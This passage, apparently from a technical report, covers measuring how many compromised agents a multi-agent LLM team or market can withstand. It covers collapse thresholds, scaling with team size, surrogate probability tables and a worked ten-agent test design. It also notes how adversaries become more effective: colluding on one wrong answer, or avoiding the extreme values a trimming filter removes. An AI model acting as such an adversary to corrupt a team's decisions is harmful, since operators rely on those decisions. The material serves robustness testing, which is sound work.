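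A failure rate can rise steeply even when the underlying damage grows smoothly, so a steep curve does not prove that there is a tipping point. In the market simulation of Zhang and colleagues, the chance of collapse rose from 10% to 90% as the share of harmful agents increased by only 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, at the four market sizes where they could measure this range. The score used to label runs as collapsed rose smoothly over the same range. Suppose a damage score grows in proportion to the adversarial share, reaches the failure limit on average at a share of 5%, and varies between runs with a standard deviation of a tenth of that limit. The failure rate then rises from 10% to 90% between shares of 4.4% and 5.6%.

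Better evidence comes from how strongly agents respond to each other. Magistrali and Shani measured how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert after seeing zero to five dismissals among its last five partners, using only the early rounds of their runs, when every agent was still honest. If honest agents dismiss with average probability m and k of the N agents are committed, a partner dismisses with probability

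φ = [k + (N − k − 1)m] / (N − 1).

They used φ to calculate how many dismissals an agent would typically remember, then used that number to calculate the agent's new probability of dismissing. Their forecast is the value of m that this calculation returns unchanged.

In the fitted model, any difference between two populations' dismissal rates shrinks by at least 9.6% with each update. The populations must therefore end up at the same rate, so an attack has no second stable state to push them into. This is not conclusive, because the uncertainty range just includes the point at which differences could stop shrinking. The forecasts for two, four and five committed agents were within one percentage point of the measured averages, but the success rule allowed an error of five points, and a constant guess of 65% would also have passed.

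### Testing whether the threshold moves with team size

A threshold could be a fixed share of the team, a fixed number of agents, or something in between. Under repeated averaging, the threshold is one committed agent in a team of any size, so the required share falls towards zero as the team grows. In the voting example, the threshold for a 50% failure rate approaches 37.5% of the team as the team grows, and the failure rate rises more steeply around that threshold.

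Magistrali and Shani's results are close to the fixed-share case. The table gives the honest agents' average probability of dismissing the alert for different population sizes.

| Committed share | 12 agents | 24 agents | 48 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 1/3 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| 1/2 | 68.8% | 68.1% | 67.4% |

Zhang and colleagues found that as the market grew from 100 to 2,000 agents, the share of harmful agents needed for a 50% chance of collapse fell from 4.7% to 2.2%, while their number rose from about 5 to 44. Across six sizes, the threshold share was roughly proportional to N^(−0.222), so doubling the market lowers the threshold share by 14% and raises the number needed by 71%. When they kept the number of harmful agents fixed, the damage became less severe as the market grew.

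Each setting had only twelve runs, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling. They drew twelve runs at random from the original twelve 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each draw, and recalculated all the thresholds and the exponent each time. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.152 to 0.283, which excludes zero. In a smaller comparison with six runs per setting and five market sizes, the intervals all included zero, so that comparison alone could not have shown that the threshold moved.

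Such a formula holds only for the team sizes tested. Extrapolating it down to ten agents would give a threshold of about 8%, or 0.8 of an agent.

### Replacing live models with stored probabilities

Simulating large populations with live models requires too many model calls to be practical. In the naming game, one round among 10,000 agents takes 20,000 calls, so 200 runs of 100 rounds for a single setting would take 400 million. Passaro and colleagues instead used surrogate policies, which are tables of a model's choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had already recorded.

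To make such a table, Flint and colleagues wrote a prompt for every possible state of an agent's memory. They read off the scores the model gave to the two allowed words, w_A and w_B, and turned them into a probability:

P(A) = e^(w_A/T) / (e^(w_A/T) + e^(w_B/T)),

where T is the temperature. At their setting of T = 0.5, a score advantage of 1 gives A a probability of 88%.

Flint and colleagues checked the tables against words the models generated, compared simulated populations with live ones, and reported close agreement. Their study had no committed agents, so it would be useful to also run a small live population just below and just above a simulated tipping point. Small errors matter most near that point because they can decide which side wins.

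The method works only when agents have few options and short memories. Doubling the memory from five exchanges to ten raises the number of possible memory states from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. The method also can't be used when agents write arguments to each other, because no table can list every possible message.

The market simulation of Zhang and colleagues simplifies more, because most of its agents followed hand-written rules. At most five of the 100 agents in the smaller market and nine of the 1,000 in the larger one used a language model. Replacing that model with five others did not change the direction of the size effect, but this is weak evidence that the result holds for language models in general, since nearly all the agents stayed the same.

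### Design choices that move a threshold

Two experiments with the same model and adversarial share can give different thresholds for several reasons:

- The stopping rule can create a threshold by itself. If adversaries count towards the total, as in the number game, enough of them can block every decision by never voting to stop.
- A longer time limit gives rare failures more chances to happen. A team with a 2% chance of failing in each round fails in 33% of 20-round runs and 70% of 60-round runs. Magistrali and Shani saw no captures within 20 rounds in one group of four populations with six committed agents, but did see them in a group that ran for 60.
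- Prompt wording changes how agents respond to each other, as in the number game and the tests of the conformity model.
- A more skilful adversary needs fewer allies, for example one that avoids the extreme numbers a trimming filter removes.
- Collusion concentrates the adversaries' influence. If three honest agents in a team of ten give the right answer and the other three give different wrong ones, four adversaries win a vote only if at least some of them agree on an answer.
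- The starting state determines how much the adversaries have to overcome. In the conformity model without bias, a minority has to exceed the tipping point to overturn an agreement, but in a very large population that starts evenly split, any committed minority, however small, tips the balance its way.

### A worked design for a ten-agent team

Suppose an operator wants to know how many compromised members a team of ten can correct for. The agents discuss a question with a known answer for ten rounds, with no vote to stop early. The team succeeds if more than half of its honest agents hold the right answer at the end. The adversaries replace honest members, run the same model as the remaining honest agents, read all messages and argue for the same wrong answer. Each run within a setting uses a different question, so the runs are close to independent.

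| Stage | Adversaries | Runs | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sweep, ten agents | 0 to 5 | 6 × 25 | 15,000 |
| Main test, ten agents | 2, 3 and 4 | 3 × 200 | 60,000 |
| All-honest teams of 8, 7 and 6 | 0 | 3 × 200 | 42,000 |
| History test, ten agents, 20 rounds | 3 | 2 × 100 | 40,000 |
| Size test, 20 agents | 4, 6 and 8 | 3 × 200 | 120,000 |

If the pilot gives 5 failures in 25 runs with two adversaries, 12 with three and 21 with four, the Wilson intervals for the failure rate are 9–39%, 30–67% and 65–94%. Two adversaries are then too few to make the team fail in half of its runs, and four are enough. Three may or may not be enough, because their interval includes 50%.

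In the main test, the team fails in 38 of 200 new runs with two adversaries, 96 of 200 with three, and 170 of 200 with four. The interval for the failure rate with three adversaries is now 41–55%, which still includes 50%. If the operator defines the threshold as the smallest number of adversaries that causes at least half of the runs to fail, the threshold is four, or 40% of the team. Four more failures with three adversaries would have lowered it to three, or 30%. Distinguishing a true rate of 48% from 50% would take about 2,400 runs, and the difference would hardly matter in practice. It is more informative to report that the team usually copes with two adversaries, fails about half the time with three, and usually fails with four.

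The all-honest teams of eight, seven and six show how much of this loss comes from having fewer honest members. If seven honest agents fail in 10% of runs without adversaries, the three adversaries account for the other 38 percentage points.

In the history test, the honest agents start with the right answer in 100 runs and with the adversaries' answer in the other 100. If the two sets of runs end far apart, and stay apart when the operator doubles the rounds, the team can hold either answer, and removing the adversaries may not restore the right one. If they end at the same level, the team's answer depends on the adversaries present and not on how the discussion began.

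The size test uses the same shares of 20%, 30% and 40% in teams of twenty. If these teams fail less often than teams of ten at 20% and more often at 40%, the threshold is roughly the same but sharper. If they fail more often at all three shares, the threshold is lower, and the operator cannot apply the result for ten agents to a larger team.
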